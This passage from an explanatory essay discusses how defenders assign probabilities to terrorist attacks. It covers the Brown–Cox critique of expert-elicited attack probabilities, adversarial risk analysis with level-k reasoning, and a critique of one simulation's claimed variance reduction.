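| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Budget concentrated on B | Budget split |
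|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would succeed.) A defender who doesn't know which situation applies can treat the three as an uncertainty set and choose the option with the best worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, which here means splitting the budget. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more deaths than the best allocation for that situation.

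The attacker in this example would pass the test, because the defence changes the number of deaths and not the chance of success, so knowing about it gives the attacker no reason to change targets. Once the analyst accounts for the research into B, a half player that picks B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4 describes the attacker exactly. The naive analysis went wrong because it used the wrong probabilities. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they object to leaving this out and asking experts for a single number.

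Ezell objected that such toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. The examples refute the claim that the usual formula, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, is always a sound guide to spending. But they can't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

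Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert forecasts. They say that experts' forecasts of what other nations, combatants and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. This is a good reason to distrust unaided expert judgement, but the study concerns political forecasts in general. None of the evidence in this exchange tests estimates of the probability of a terrorist attack.

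### Adversarial risk analysis

Analysts can also assign probabilities to an attacker's choices by reasoning from the attacker's point of view. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out several versions of this approach, which combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that the combination is meant to fix a weakness in each method. Standard game theory assumes that the players know each other's aims and beliefs, while conventional risk analysis does not account for an opponent's strategic thinking.

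Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues' *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* gives an example in which a defender decides whether to protect a target, and an attacker sees the decision and then decides whether to attack. On the attacker's scale, a failed attack is worth 0, a successful one 1, and not attacking some number u in between. The attacker therefore attacks if it believes the probability of success is greater than u.

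The defender doesn't know u or the attacker's beliefs, so it gives each a range of possible values. In the example, low values of u are more likely than high ones. The attacker's estimate of success lies between 0.5 and 1 if the target is unprotected, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if it is protected. A computer draws many combinations of these values at random and finds that the attacker would attack in about 92% of them without protection and 43% with it, so protection deters more than half of the attacks.

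The attacker is now a half player whose odds depend on the defender's visible action, as the odds of a skid depend on a driver's speed. The defender can still calculate averages, as Ezell and co-authors wanted, using probabilities that are an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) gives the principle behind this, which is that the probabilities must depend on any decision the adversary observes.

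The method is harder to apply when the attacker can't see the defender's choice. The attacker then has to guess what the defender will do, the defender has to guess the attacker's guess, and so on. Banks and colleagues describe level-k thinking as one way to end this regress. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. They report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

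In the radio example, misjudging the jammer's reasoning by one level can greatly reduce the sender's chance of delivery. If the jammer tosses a fair coin, the sender should use A. A jammer that expects this will jam A, so a sender who foresees it should use B, which delivers with probability 0.6. But if the jammer thinks one step further, it will jam B, and the probability falls to 0.2. The cautious mixture delivers with probability 0.48, and the sender doesn't have to guess how many steps ahead the jammer thinks.

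Analysts also have to provide many more inputs, and Banks and colleagues acknowledge that every version of the method takes considerable effort. Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that the extra questions are worthwhile because they are easier to answer than a direct question about the probability of an attack. They add that Tetlock and Dan Gardner attribute much of the best forecasters' success to breaking hard questions into simpler ones.

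They support this with a simulation in which direct estimates had a variance of about 0.056 and their own estimates had a variance of about 0.00002. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smaller variance is entirely sampling error. Each of their estimates came from 10,000 random draws using the same assumptions about the attacker, and under those assumptions the probability of an attack on an unprotected target is 2/3. The sampling variance of such an estimate is 2/3 × 1/3 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.000022. More draws would bring it closer to zero even if every assumption about the attacker were wrong. Testing whether the method predicts attackers better than direct judgement does would require comparing its forecasts with what real attackers did.
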